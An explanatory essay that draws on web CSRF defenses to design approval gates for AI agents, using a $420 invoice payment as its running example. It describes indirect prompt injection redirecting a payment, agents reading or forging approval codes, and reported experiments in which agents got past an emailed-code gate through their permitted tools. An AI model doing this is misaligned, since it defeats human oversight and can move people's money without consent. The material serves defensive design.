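# What web request-forgery defenses teach about binding human approvals to agent actions

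## Request forgery and the approval step of an AI agent

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is an attack in which another site makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. Web developers have worked on defenses against it since at least the mid-2000s. A related weakness now appears in AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses operations to run on a person's behalf. Many agents ask for the person's approval before they make a payment, delete something or send a message. If the approval does not specify the exact action, it can authorize a different one, much as a browser's cookie can authenticate a request the user never meant to send.

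### Cookies, sessions and state-changing requests

HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, carries almost no information from one request to the next, so servers use cookies to link requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current draft of the cookie standard, describes how a server sends the browser a short string and the browser returns it with every later request within the cookie's scope. After a sign-in, the string is commonly a session identifier, which the server uses to look up the state it has stored about the user, called the session. The user types a password once, and from then on the server treats any request that arrives with the cookie as the user's.

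Browsers distinguish an origin, which is a scheme, host and port, from a site, which is a registered domain with all its subdomains. A company's application and its marketing blog, on two subdomains of one domain, therefore belong to the same site but have different origins. The difference matters because, as Valsorda (2025) points out in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, origins within one site can deserve very different levels of trust. For example, an attacker may find it much easier to plant a script in an old blog than in an administration panel.

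The browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one origin from reading another origin's pages, but a page may still make the browser send a request to any network address. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) treats this permission as the starting point of the attack. The permission survives largely for historical reasons, and Valsorda notes that some single sign-on systems, in which one site vouches for a user to another, would break without cookies on cross-site requests.

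Most such requests are harmless because they only fetch something. The dangerous ones are state-changing requests, which MDN's guide for web developers, *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, defines as requests that carry out some action for the user, such as buying a product or making an appointment. HTTP separates the two kinds by method. GET is a "safe" method that should only retrieve data, while POST, which many forms use, may change things on the server. Some sites let GET requests change state anyway, which makes forgery even easier because a browser sends a GET request just to load an image.

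### One forged transfer

MDN illustrates the attack with a bank. A customer has signed in, so the browser holds the bank's session cookie. The bank's transfer page has a form with two fields, recipient and amount, and when the customer submits it, the browser sends both values along with the cookie. Later the customer visits an unrelated page with a form that has the same two fields, which the page's author has already filled in. The page makes the browser submit this form to the bank. The browser may attach the bank's cookie because the request is going to the bank, although cookie settings can now prevent this in many cases. If the cookie is attached, the server finds the customer's session and moves the money.

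The attacker never learns the cookie. The browser stores it and adds it to the request, so the attacker needs only the address of the transfer form and the names of its fields. The attacker doesn't need the response either. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading the bank's confirmation, but by then the transfer has happened. A longer password or an encrypted connection would not have prevented it, because the request came from the customer's own browser, over a good connection, with a genuine cookie.

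According to MDN, a site is vulnerable to request forgery if it changes state in response to HTTP requests, relies only on cookies to validate that a request came from an authenticated user, and uses only request parameters that an attacker can predict. Synchronizer tokens remove the last condition by adding an unpredictable value, which the server puts in its own page and requires the request to include.

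In 2008, Princeton researchers Bill Zeller and Edward Felten disclosed a real flaw like the one in the bank example. *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* (Zeller, 2008) describes it as the first CSRF flaw the two knew of that let an attacker transfer money out of a financial institution. The bank was ING Direct, according to SC Magazine's *Popular websites fall victim to CSRF exploits*, and the flaw also let an attacker open accounts in a customer's name. The bank had fixed it by the beginning of October that year.

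### What the server fails to check

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists CSRF as number 352. Under the definition in *CWE-352*, a web application has this weakness when it does not, or cannot, sufficiently verify that the user who sent a request intended to send it. The forged bank transfer passes an identity check because it came from the customer's own browser, even though the customer did not intend it. The entry gives an example of code that relies on such a check, rejecting anyone without a valid session before it updates a user's profile. This does not stop forgery, because the forged request comes through a browser that already has a valid session.

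The words "or cannot" matter because, where the three conditions hold, a genuine transfer and a forged one may look the same in everything the server examines. The designers then have to include something in the genuine request that the forged one lacks, or use some further fact about where the request started.

Intent is also hard to determine by reading code. MITRE's CSRF entry rates automated static analysis as having limited effectiveness because each application has its own unwritten policy about which requests an outsider may trigger and which require strong confidence that the user intends them. Syntax alone does not distinguish a harmless link that launches a search from a harmful one that changes a password. Among other remedies, the entry suggests that developers identify especially dangerous operations and send a separate confirmation request before performing them. An agent's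 approval step is much the same remedy, although the entry does not explain how to tie the confirmation to the operation.

### The confused deputy

MITRE treats CSRF as a composite, a weakness that arises only when several others are present together. One required part is the "confused deputy", a program that holds authority from one party and uses it on a target chosen by another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the incident behind the name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

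Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also wrote statistics about language use to a file in its own system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

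Hardy finds it hard to assign blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. A check for the directory's name would block people with a right to files in it, and a check for the billing file's name would miss every other sensitive file. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the licence, with no way to express which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user with no right to the billing file could then have given the compiler only the file's name, which would not have granted access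 to it.

A browser with a cookie is in the same position as the compiler. In the security section of the draft cookie standard, Bingler and colleagues write that cookies encourage developers to separate designation (the address that identifies what to act on) from authorization (the cookie that permits the action). Authority that attaches to a request automatically, no matter who chose the request's contents, is called ambient authority. Cookies are the usual example, but a user's position on a network can also be ambient authority if a machine behind a company firewall accepts any request from an inside address. The draft standard mentions a capability-style alternative, which puts a secret in the address itself so that whoever names the resource must also supply the secret, but it notes that this is not a complete solution.

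### From a proposed tool call to an executed one

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and what it has gathered so far, then produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. Surrounding software, often called a harness, runs the operation and returns the result, and the model proposes the next call.

Approval interrupts this loop. In coding agents, according to *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), the model proposes a call, the harness checks it, the human approves it and the tool executes it. The harness checks the call against existing rules, such as lists of permitted and forbidden commands, sandbox limits, or standing permissions, which approve a class of later actions in advance ("always allow"). The person sees a request only when these rules don't settle the matter. The executor is the component that carries out the call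 and can refuse it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) places it in a gateway on a separate host, out of the agent's reach. In other systems, it may be part of the same program as the agent.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay a supplier $420 for invoice 1187. The agent opens the invoice, finds the account number and proposes a payment call with three arguments: the invoice, the amount and the destination account. Because the call would send money out of the company, the harness pauses and shows the manager an approval card, which describes the pending action. The manager reads the card and approves the payment. The executor, which can use the company's bank credentials, then makes the payment.

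When the manager clicks to approve, the executor receives a record of the approval. If the record shows only that the manager approved this run of the agent, or allowed the payment tool for this session, the executor has no basis for refusing a call that pays $4,200, pays a different account, or pays the same invoice twice. Such an approval is unbound because it names a session, run or tool but not the exact action. A bound approval is valid only for the exact action it commits to, here a payment of $420 to this account for invoice 1187. It usually identifies that action with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the call.

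Wang observes that the approval step rests on a rarely stated assumption that the executed action is the same as the approved one. In tests of one production coding harness, Wang found that this assumption can fail during ordinary tasks with no attacker present.

Approval steps are common in production agent systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 such systems as of April 2026 and found some form of runtime approval in 15 of them, or 71 percent. Sixteen limited what the agent could access, and 14 had written policies. The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed internal mechanisms. It counted systems that offer approval and did not measure how often people turn it off.

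Most of these systems ask about single commands or calls. Some ask for approval of a whole plan, and some let one answer cover a session. The "always allow" button is the most common way to reduce the number of prompts, and Wang and colleagues consider it the worst for long-term security, since every click widens what the agent may do without asking. Even a system that asks about each command can fail to bind the approval to that command, because it can record only that the person said yes. The survey coded runtime approval along six dimensions, including what triggers a prompt, what the user can answer and how much the prompt shows. None of the six covers whether the system checks, after the click, that the call it runs is the one the person saw.

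### Who chooses the target

In the bank example, a foreign page chose the recipient. Reading foreign text is a large part of an agent's job. In prompt injection, an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. This is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and leaves the text where the agent will find it, in a document or on a web page.

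Many security engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a database runs data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this comparison is misleading. Programmers can separate commands from data so that the database never confuses them. A language model predicts what comes next from a single sequence of text, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so the problem may never go away entirely. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and focusing on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model has read. His argument about how models process text seems strong, and if he is right, the executor is the place to protect invoice 1187.

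Suppose that while looking for the invoice, the agent reads an email that gives different bank details for the supplier. If the agent takes the account number from the email, the manager has supplied the authority and the email's author has supplied the target. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), which tests agents that operate a web browser, describes the same structure, in which the signed-in session supplies the authority and the page designates the target. It traces this structure through CSRF back to Hardy's compiler.

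| On the web | With an agent | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Agent | The deputy, which acts with its user's authority |
| Cookie | The agent's credentials | Authority that goes along whoever chose the action |
| Foreign page | Untrusted content the agent reads | Source of the target and the details |
| Server | Executor | Last place where a check can stop the action |

### Where the correspondence is inexact

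In a forged transfer, the customer was looking at another page and never decided to send the money. Good evidence that the customer used the bank's own form largely solves this problem. With an unbound approval, someone did make a decision, but about a different action. The manager saw a genuine card and approved a genuine payment of $420, so evidence of a decision does little to show that the manager approved the call now being executed. The executor has to check that call against what the manager approved.

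The cookie row of the table is therefore also incomplete, because a badly designed approval step can add to the ambient authority it was meant to limit. Before the click, the agent's credentials are the only authority that applies automatically. After the click, an unbound approval acts like a second cookie, valid for whatever call the agent makes next within the run or session. Kodathala and colleagues likewise note that an approval that names a run, a tool or a session remains usable for arguments the approver never saw.

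A browser submits a foreign page's form mostly unchanged and has a record of which page started the request. An agent, however, composes the call itself from everything it has read, and you can't tell from the account number in the finished payment call whether it came from the invoice or the email.

On the web, the bank owns the server, and a hostile page cannot control the code that checks the request. An agent, by contrast, may share a machine or even a process with its executor, and it often writes the description that the approver reads. Kodathala and colleagues therefore set two requirements for an approval that protects an action. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. Designers of CSRF defenses can largely take the first requirement for granted because they assume that the browser is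 not compromised.

Finally, request forgery always involves an attacker, but a payment can differ from what the manager approved simply because the agent made a mistake. The agent might retry after a timeout and pay invoice 1187 twice, or use the supplier's old account number from last year's invoice. The executor cannot distinguish these mistakes from an attack, but it doesn't need to, because in both cases it checks whether the call is the one the manager approved and whether it has already run.

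## Tying a request to a session with synchronizer tokens

The forged bank transfer works because an attacker can fill in every field of the form in advance. A synchronizer token is an extra field whose value the attacker can't predict.

### The token exchange

When the customer opens the transfer page, the bank's server generates a long random token, records it with the customer's session, and writes it into the form as a hidden field, which the browser submits with the other fields but does not display. When the customer enters a recipient and an amount and submits the form, the browser sends both, along with the token and the session cookie. The server uses the cookie to find the session and moves the money only if the token in the request matches the one it recorded.

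A foreign page can still make the customer's browser send a transfer request, and the browser may attach the cookie. But the page cannot supply the token, because the token is too long to guess and the same-origin policy stops the page's scripts from reading it in the bank's form. Unlike the cookie, the token is not ambient authority, because the browser sends it only when a page includes it in the request.

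Pages that send requests through JavaScript can put the token in an extra header instead of a form field, as MDN explains. According to *Cookie Crumbles* (Squarcina, Adão and colleagues, 2023), some implementations keep one secret for the whole session and derive every token from it, while others generate a new secret for each request. A new token for each request is safer because someone who discovers it after use cannot use it again. However, *Where We Stand (or Fall)* (Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2021) reviewed the defenses in 44 popular web frameworks, the libraries on which developers build sites, and found only one that issued a unique token for every request.

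### What the server compares the token with

Barth and colleagues describe four designs, which differ in where the server gets the value it expects. The simplest reuses the session identifier from the cookie as the token. The site stores nothing new, and anyone who could guess the token could already use the account. But the identifier now appears in the text of the page, and people share pages by email or upload them to a browser maker's bug tracker. Anyone who reads such a page can impersonate the user until the session expires.

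A session-independent nonce is a random value that the server puts in a separate cookie when the browser first visits. Strictly, a nonce is used only once, but these sites may reuse the same one for many requests. The server checks that the token in the request matches the value in that cookie. Developers now call this a double-submit cookie because the browser submits the value twice. It suits sites that store no session state on the server, but nothing ties the value to the user's session.

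With a session-dependent nonce, the server records which token belongs to which session, as the bank does in the exchange above. The drawback is that the site has to maintain and consult a large table.

A keyed hash, or HMAC, replaces the table with a calculation. It turns a secret key and a message into a short value that nobody can compute without the key. The server uses its key K and the session identifier s to compute

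token = HMAC(K, s)

and writes the result into the form. When a request arrives, the server takes s from the session cookie, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Any of the site's servers can do this if they share K. Someone who learns the token cannot work back to s, so a shared page no longer gives away the account. Likaj and colleagues describe a variant that also includes a timestamp, which lets the server reject old tokens.

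| Design | Value the server compares with the token | Tied to one session? | What a person who learns the token can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | The session cookie | Yes | Use the account directly |
| Session-independent nonce (double-submit) | A separate cookie | No | Forge requests from that browser |
| Session-dependent nonce | The server's own record | Yes | Forge requests in that session |
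| HMAC of the session identifier | A value the server recalculates | Yes | Forge requests in that session |

Barth and colleagues recommended the HMAC to sites that had to write their own defense, but framework developers have more often chosen double-submit cookies. Likaj and colleagues found some defense in 41 frameworks. Of these, 22 used double-submit cookies, 12 of them with an HMAC, and 18 used plain synchronizer tokens.

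### Tokens and approvals that someone else can read

Valsorda observes in *Cross-Site Request Forgery* that tokens turn a forgery problem into a leak problem, because an attacker who obtains a token can still forge the request. Barth and colleagues found such a leak in NoForge, a 2006 research tool that automatically added tokens to existing sites. It appended the token to every link on a page, including links to other sites, so those sites received the visitor's token. Even without tokens on those links, the token could have leaked through the Referer header, in which browsers send the address of the page a visitor came from, since that address could contain the token. Likaj and colleagues list less obvious leaks. For example, a server can leak a token through its response time if it stops comparing at the first wrong character, because it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins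 with more correct characters.

On the web, the same-origin policy stops scripts from other origins from reading the bank's form. Often no such barrier separates an agent from the approval. The agent may read the manager's email, write in the chat where the manager answers, or run on the computer where the manager clicks to approve. Kodathala and colleagues call an approval readable if the agent can observe or reconstruct an accepted response, forgeable if it can compute one without the person, and answerable if it can use the channel that carries the response. A typed "yes" in the agent's own chat is answerable. A one-time code is readable if it goes to an inbox the agent can open, or if the secret that generates it is in a file on the agent's machine. In these cases, the right response does not prove to the executor that the manager approved the request.

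Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) prove in *I-HITL* that no protocol, whatever its message format, can secure approvals if everything between the person and the service that carries out the action passes through a platform the agent controls, such as the person's computer. A secure protocol would have the service accept genuine approvals and never accept an approval of something the person was not shown or did not approve.

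The proof assumes that the person starts without a secret shared with the service and follows a known procedure. The platform sees everything the person receives, so it can work out what the person would send to approve a request. It can then send that message itself even when the person refuses. The service receives the same message either way, so it cannot tell whether the person approved.

The person therefore needs a trusted device, or an equivalent such as a visit to a bank branch. Breckenridge and colleagues show that a secure protocol exists exactly when both of these conditions hold:

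- The device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or it can receive something from the person that the agent cannot forge.
- The service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or it can receive something from the device that the agent cannot forge.

A phone with its own screen and buttons can meet the condition on the person's side. In one of the protocols in the proof, the device shows the person the pending action with a fresh code, and the person types the code into the compromised computer. The agent can then read the code but gains nothing from it, because the device accepts the code only for the action it displayed.

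The theorem assumes the agent controls the whole platform, but many agents do not. Ordinary tool access can still be enough to get past an approval gate. In experiments with ten models, Breckenridge and colleagues found that some agents could do this when their permitted tools reached the resources behind the gate. One gate used emailed codes to protect a cryptocurrency wallet's spending cap. The provider, Circle, has since warned in its documentation against giving agents access to email.

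Hiding a signing key from an agent does not help much if the agent can still request signatures. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) notes that many agents' keys are in files or memory that the agents' own processes can read. A hardware keystore can hold a key without releasing it, but once a signing session is open, it cannot distinguish a request the operator intended from one that came from text the agent read. The paper's design therefore requires asking a person whenever the operator has made no commitment in advance.

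That question must also reach the person by a route the agent cannot use. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has a similar feature called URL mode. It sends users to an external page for sensitive interactions that must not pass through the client, the software on the agent's side of the connection.

### Genuine tokens from the wrong session

A double-submit check can fail even if the token never leaks. The server compares two values from the same request and has no record of its own, so anyone who can choose both values can make them match. Cookies make this possible because they are not confined to one origin. A server on one subdomain may set a cookie for the whole site, and the server that receives the cookie cannot tell which server set it. An attacker who took over a company's neglected blog could thus overwrite the token cookie of its payment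 application. Barth and colleagues noted in 2008 that someone who controlled the user's network connection could also overwrite cookies, even if the application used only encrypted connections.

Some sites sign the token, which Valsorda calls "ineffectual" unless the signature ties the token to a user. An outsider cannot produce the server's signature, but an attacker with an ordinary account already has a validly signed token, and a server that checks only the signature will accept that token in anyone's session. An HMAC of the session identifier prevents this because it differs for each session.

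Another repair is to begin the cookie's name with "\_\_Host-". Browsers then accept the cookie only over an encrypted connection and limit it to the exact host that set it, so a sibling subdomain cannot replace it. Squarcina and colleagues point out that this may not suit a site whose users log in on one subdomain and work on another. In June 2022, they found only 133 origins using the prefix on popular websites, up from 77 a year earlier.

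Agent software can repeat the double-submit arrangement. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the libraries that run an agent's loop, and found that approvals were generally unsigned flags in a run's stored state. If the agent can write to that state, the executor compares the agent's request with the agent's own record. The executor should keep the record of what the manager approved where the agent cannot change it.

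A signed approval can also come from the wrong person or the wrong session. Suppose a colleague in another department approves a payment on a phone with a passkey, a signing key that the phone holds for its owner. The signature is genuine, but the executor must reject it for the manager's payment. It must check that the key belongs to someone who may approve payments from this account, and that the approval was for this user, agent and session. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built includes all three in the data it uses to compute the digest that the phone signs.

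*SUDP* (2026), a protocol that lets agents use secrets on a person's behalf, also requires each authorization to specify who may redeem it. The user's grant contains a secret key, so the protocol requires end-to-end confidentiality when the grant leaves the user. Without it, someone who intercepted the grant could get the key, even if the user's signature were checked.

### Forms and tools that skip the check

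A token protects only the requests for which the server requires one. Valsorda considers this the main problem with tokens, because developers have to add them to every form and every other POST request. MDN likewise tells developers to find all the state-changing requests on their site. NoForge was meant to add the tokens automatically by rewriting each page as the server sent it, but it missed forms that JavaScript built later in the browser. Gmail, Flickr and Digg all built forms that way at the time.

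Frameworks have not reliably prevented request forgery. Of the 44 that Likaj and colleagues reviewed, 28 had a built-in defense, and 17 of those left it off by default. The researchers counted 157 security risks across 37 frameworks. Only ten concerned token generation, while 80 were implementation mistakes, such as failing to check GET requests that a developer had allowed to change state. Most of the 157 risks mattered only under particular conditions, but the researchers judged 17 to be directly exploitable.

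The payment tool may not be the agent's only way to pay invoice 1187. The agent might also be able to open the bank's website in a signed-in browser or run a script that uses the same bank credentials, and an approval prompt on the payment tool would not stop either. The approval check has to cover every way of paying, and the simplest way to do that is to give the credentials only to an executor that always performs the check.

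Kodathala and colleagues do this with their gateway, which holds the credentials and carries out every consequential action. If nobody has defined what arguments a tool takes, the gateway always asks for approval, so forgetting a tool leads to an extra prompt rather than the missing check that usually results from forgetting a web form. Their guarantees do not cover an agent that escapes its sandbox and reaches the bank without going through the gateway.

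Breckenridge and colleagues put the check in the service itself, where a real bank would have it. The drawback is that the provider has to change its software. Protecting files on the user's computer would require a separate local service that controls access to them and is isolated from the agent.

### Login requests and the approver's first credential

A login request normally arrives before the user has a session, so the server has nothing to tie a token to, and developers often left login forms unprotected. In login CSRF, which Barth and colleagues introduced, the attacker forges a login request with their own username and password, so they don't need the victim's. The victim's browser is then signed in to the attacker's account, and the victim may not notice. On a search engine that saved searches, the victim's searches would go into the attacker's history. On PayPal, a victim who entered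 a credit card could have added it to the attacker's account.

Forged logins were easy to miss because people usually thought of CSRF as "session riding". RequestRodeo, a defense from 2006, was designed with that view and removed cookies from cross-site requests. This doesn't stop a forged login, which doesn't need the victim's cookie.

To protect a login form with a token, a site can create a pre-session, an anonymous session for a visitor who hasn't logged in yet. The form contains a token tied to the pre-session, and the site moves the user to a real session once the password is correct. Squarcina and colleagues tested 12 frameworks that use synchronizer tokens and found that in seven, the defense could fail against an attacker able to set cookies from a sibling subdomain. Nearly all of the seven kept the same secret after login, so a token issued before login remained valid afterwards.

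The fix is to generate a new secret at login. Squarcina and colleagues verified this fix with ProVerif, an automatic checker for security protocols. After they reported the problem, the developers of Symfony, a PHP framework, and Passport, a login library for JavaScript, changed their software to clear the old secret.

An approval system has a similar weakness at setup, when the executor first records the manager's key and has no earlier key to check it against. If the agent can register its own key in the manager's name, every approval it later forges will have a valid signature and pass every check. Login CSRF works in the other direction, by logging the victim into the attacker's account, but both attacks link a person to the wrong credentials before the ordinary checks begin.

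Kodathala and colleagues therefore require a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's channels, before a user can register a first passkey. When they removed this precaution from their model in Tamarin, another protocol verifier, all four properties they retested failed, including the basic one that the executor runs only what the person approved.

Breckenridge and colleagues include enrollment in their definition of security too, and assume the agent may interfere throughout. They suggest a person could enroll a device from a session that began before the agent gained control of the computer. Even then, the service needs evidence that the new key is inside the device and not in the agent's memory.

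Some phones and hardware keys can provide this evidence through attestation, a signed statement that the device generated the key itself. The service can check the statement against a key from the manufacturer or the maker of the operating system. The statement can also show whether the owner can copy the key out of the device, which matters if a manager tired of prompts might give the key to the agent. Replacing a lost phone needs as much care as registering the first one, because a reset link sent to an inbox the agent can read would let the agent enroll a key.

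### The amount on the form

Suppose the manager pays invoice 1187 by hand on the bank's own page. The form contains a token and the amount, $420. If the amount changes to $4,200 before the form is sent, perhaps because of a typing mistake, the browser sends the same cookie and token, and the server's comparison still succeeds. This happens because the token, HMAC(K, s), is computed from the site's key and the session identifier, neither of which depends on what is in the form.

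This stops a foreign page because a matching token is good evidence that the request came from a page the bank served in this session, but the token is not evidence about the request's contents. An approval tied only to the right manager, phone and session would have the same gap. The executor can refuse the larger payment only if the approval depends on the amount.

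## Tying an approval to one exact action, used once

An executor can check a call only against what the approval specifies. Designers therefore must decide how much detail an approval specifies and how many times the executor will accept it.

### What an approval can name

The broadest approvals name only a session or a tool. A narrower one names the exact arguments of a call. The narrowest also names the resolved effect, meaning what the call will do given the current state of the files, accounts and records it touches. Suppose the manager has just approved the payment for invoice 1187:

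| The approval names | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| The session | Any call the agent makes before the session ends |
| The payment tool | Any payment, whatever the amount or account |
| The exact arguments | $420 to the approved account for invoice 1187, even if someone else has paid it in the meantime |
| The resolved effect | The same payment, but only while the facts behind it still hold, such as the invoice being unpaid |

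*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares approving a tool with approving a call, using definitions and proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. In its example, Alice's agent repeatedly reads an email, reads a reply that Alice has approved, and sends that reply. The agent's memory also contains private data that the task never requires it to send. An outsider's email may cause the model to try to send a message of its own before the approved reply.

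With tool approval, Alice's consent permits the next message, whatever it contains. If the unplanned message goes first, it sends out the private data and uses up the approval, so the monitor, which allows or denies each call, refuses the reply Alice wanted to send. Limiting an approval to one use is therefore not enough if the approval names only a tool.

With call approval, the monitor allows only a message identical to the approved reply. An observer who sees only the contents and order of the messages learns nothing extra from the injection, but one who also sees their timing may learn a little. If the private data equals the reply, the unplanned message passes the check and the reply goes out one step early, which reveals that the two are equal.

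Dongol counts a leak against an agent only if the same leak does not occur in a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys text from outsiders. The proofs assume that trusted software fixed the plan before the agent read anything untrusted, and they cover only leaks of information. They don't cover a payment to the wrong account that reveals nothing, but the point about tool approval also applies to such payments. If the manager approves only the payment tool, a wrong payment can use up the approval before the supplier is paid.

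### Payment codes tied to an amount and a payee

European payment law has an older form of call approval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for how banks and other payment providers authenticate a customer who pays online. The provider must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once.

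For remote payments, the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The payer must learn the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The provider must accept the code only for that amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider also has to protect the information on the payer's screen from alteration until the payment is complete.

Under the recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018), a provider may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic proofs as long as they meet the security requirements. A one-time password that depends only on the time would not be enough for dynamic linking, because it would be equally valid for $420 and $4,200.

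The regulation does not say how the code should identify the payee. Some hardware tokens accept only digits, while IBANs, the account numbers used across Europe, often contain letters. The European Banking Authority's published answer, *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, allows a code computed from a meaningful part of the IBAN, or even from none of it, as long as changing the payee still invalidates the code. A code computed from the digits alone would stay the same if only a letter changed, so the bank would need another check to meet that condition.

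Batch payments have a similar gap. The code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but the text does not require it to be specific to each payee's share. If a batch paid $420 to one supplier and $4,200 to another, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees.

The Council of the EU adopted its position on successor rules on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

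Kodathala and colleagues base approvals of agent actions on dynamic linking, which ties an approval to an amount and a payee, but they extend it to every argument. An amount and a payee can't describe deleting a folder or sending an email. Even for a payment, they don't identify the invoice, so the agent could pay the right supplier the right amount and record it against the wrong invoice.

### From a call to a digest

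To bind an approval to every argument, the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues computes a digest of the whole call:

h = H(canon(call))

Here canon writes the call in its canonical form, and H is SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces a 256-bit digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, so the gateway can treat two canonical calls as identical if their digests match.

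Without a canonical form, the same payment could produce many digests. One program might write the amount as 420 and another as 420.0, or list the account and the invoice in a different order. The gateway uses a published standard that fixes details like these for JSON, a common text format for structured data.

Small departures from the standard can change the digest. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also binds approvals to a digest, writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample numbers, and three would have produced a different digest in a verifier written in another language. This error is safe because the verifier would reject a valid approval, not accept a wrong one.

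A canonical form is dangerous if it discards something the tool later uses, because two different actions could then share a digest and an approval of one would work for the other. The gateway reduces this risk by running the canonical call itself, so the tool never receives a detail that the digest left out.

Each tool also has a fixed list of typed arguments, and the gateway denies any call with an argument not on the list. A call may contain at most one amount and one currency. The gateway turns file paths into absolute paths and lower-cases email addresses before it computes the digest. It treats a shell command as a list of separate arguments, not as one string that a shell could split differently.

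The canonical call includes the tool, its arguments, the user, session and agent, and the request's issue and expiry times. It omits the agent's explanation for the call, since the explanation does not affect what the tool does.

### Signing the digest and running the stored call

The manager approves through WebAuthn, the web standard for signing in with passkeys. Normally a website sends the device a fresh random challenge, and the device signs it to prove its owner is present. Kodathala and colleagues put the action into the challenge, so an ordinary passkey signature also covers the payment.

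1. The agent sends the payment call to the gateway. The gateway computes h, stores the call as pending, and gives the agent only an identifier, id.
2. The manager opens an approval page on a phone. The gateway serves this page directly to the phone, with an approval card it has generated from the stored call.
3. The gateway computes a challenge, c, and the phone signs it once the manager has unlocked the passkey. The signature also covers the origin of the page.
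4. The gateway checks the signature with the manager's public key and marks the request as approved.
5. The agent sends id again. The gateway marks the approval as consumed and runs the stored call.

The challenge is a second digest:

c = H(canon({label, h, id, n, g}))

The label marks the message as an approval, and n is a nonce. The last item, g, is the digest of a standing permission if the manager grants one at the same time, and is empty otherwise. Because h describes only the action, the message needs the identifier and the nonce to prevent the manager's signature for one pending request from approving another.

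The designers encode the five items as a structured object because simply joining them could be ambiguous. Joining "12" and "3" gives the same result as joining "1" and "23", so one signature could fit two different combinations.

With a passkey, the phone signs the challenge without displaying it, so the manager sees only what the approval page shows. The signature proves which digest the phone signed, but not that the manager read the payment details.

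If the bank or another service can check approvals itself, the gateway can instead issue a short-lived signed token that contains h along with the service's name, an expiry time and a unique number. The service verifies the token and accepts it only once.

The cryptography adds little delay. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature, excluding network delay and the time a person takes to decide.

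### Invoice 1187 after the click

Let h₁ be the digest of the payment the manager approved: $420 to the supplier's account for invoice 1187.

Suppose the agent comes back with id and a call that names a different account. The new call's digest, h₂, doesn't match h₁, so the gateway refuses the call and runs nothing. If the agent sends only id, the gateway pays the account in the stored call. To pay the new account, the agent would have to make a new request, and the manager would receive a new card.

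If the agent sends id again after a successful payment, the gateway finds the approval already consumed and refuses. The gateway has to check and change that status in one atomic step, with no other operation in between. Otherwise, if two requests arrived together, the gateway might find the approval unused both times and pay twice.

This rule limits the approval to one use, but the company could still pay the invoice twice. The agent could submit a second request for the same $420, with a new identifier and nonce, and a manager who had forgotten the first payment might approve it. To catch this, the executor or the company's accounting system would have to check whether anyone has already paid invoice 1187.

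An approval can also expire. If it was valid for ten minutes and the agent returns after an hour, the gateway refuses the payment, even though the account and amount are the same. The agent cannot extend the deadline by editing the request, because the expiry time is part of the call from which the gateway computed h₁. Expiry also limits how much can change between the manager's decision and the payment.

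A lost reply is harder to handle. The gateway marks the approval as consumed and sends the payment to the bank, but the connection fails before the bank answers. The bank may or may not have paid. If the gateway tries again, the bank may pay twice. If the gateway reports a failure and the manager approves a replacement, the first request may still reach the bank, and both payments may go through.

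*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) treats this kind of recovery as part of authorization. Its system ties each approved use to a reservation that stays occupied while the outcome is unknown. It also relies on an idempotency key, a label that the service uses to recognize repeated requests and ties to the exact contents of the original. An identical repeat returns the original result without a second payment, and a request that reuses the key with different contents fails.

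If the service reports that it made the payment, the matter is settled. The absence of a reply is not evidence that nothing happened, so AID-Guard allows a replacement only after two conditions are met. The service must confirm that the first request had no effect, and it must block that request from taking effect later. The system may then release the reservation or pass it to a single successor. If E(r) is the set of effects charged to reservation r, the guarantee is

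|E(r)| ≤ 1

even when a replacement takes over. The guarantee depends on the service supporting these features. Where it does not, AID-Guard leaves the payment unresolved and does not retry, and someone has to find out from the service what happened.

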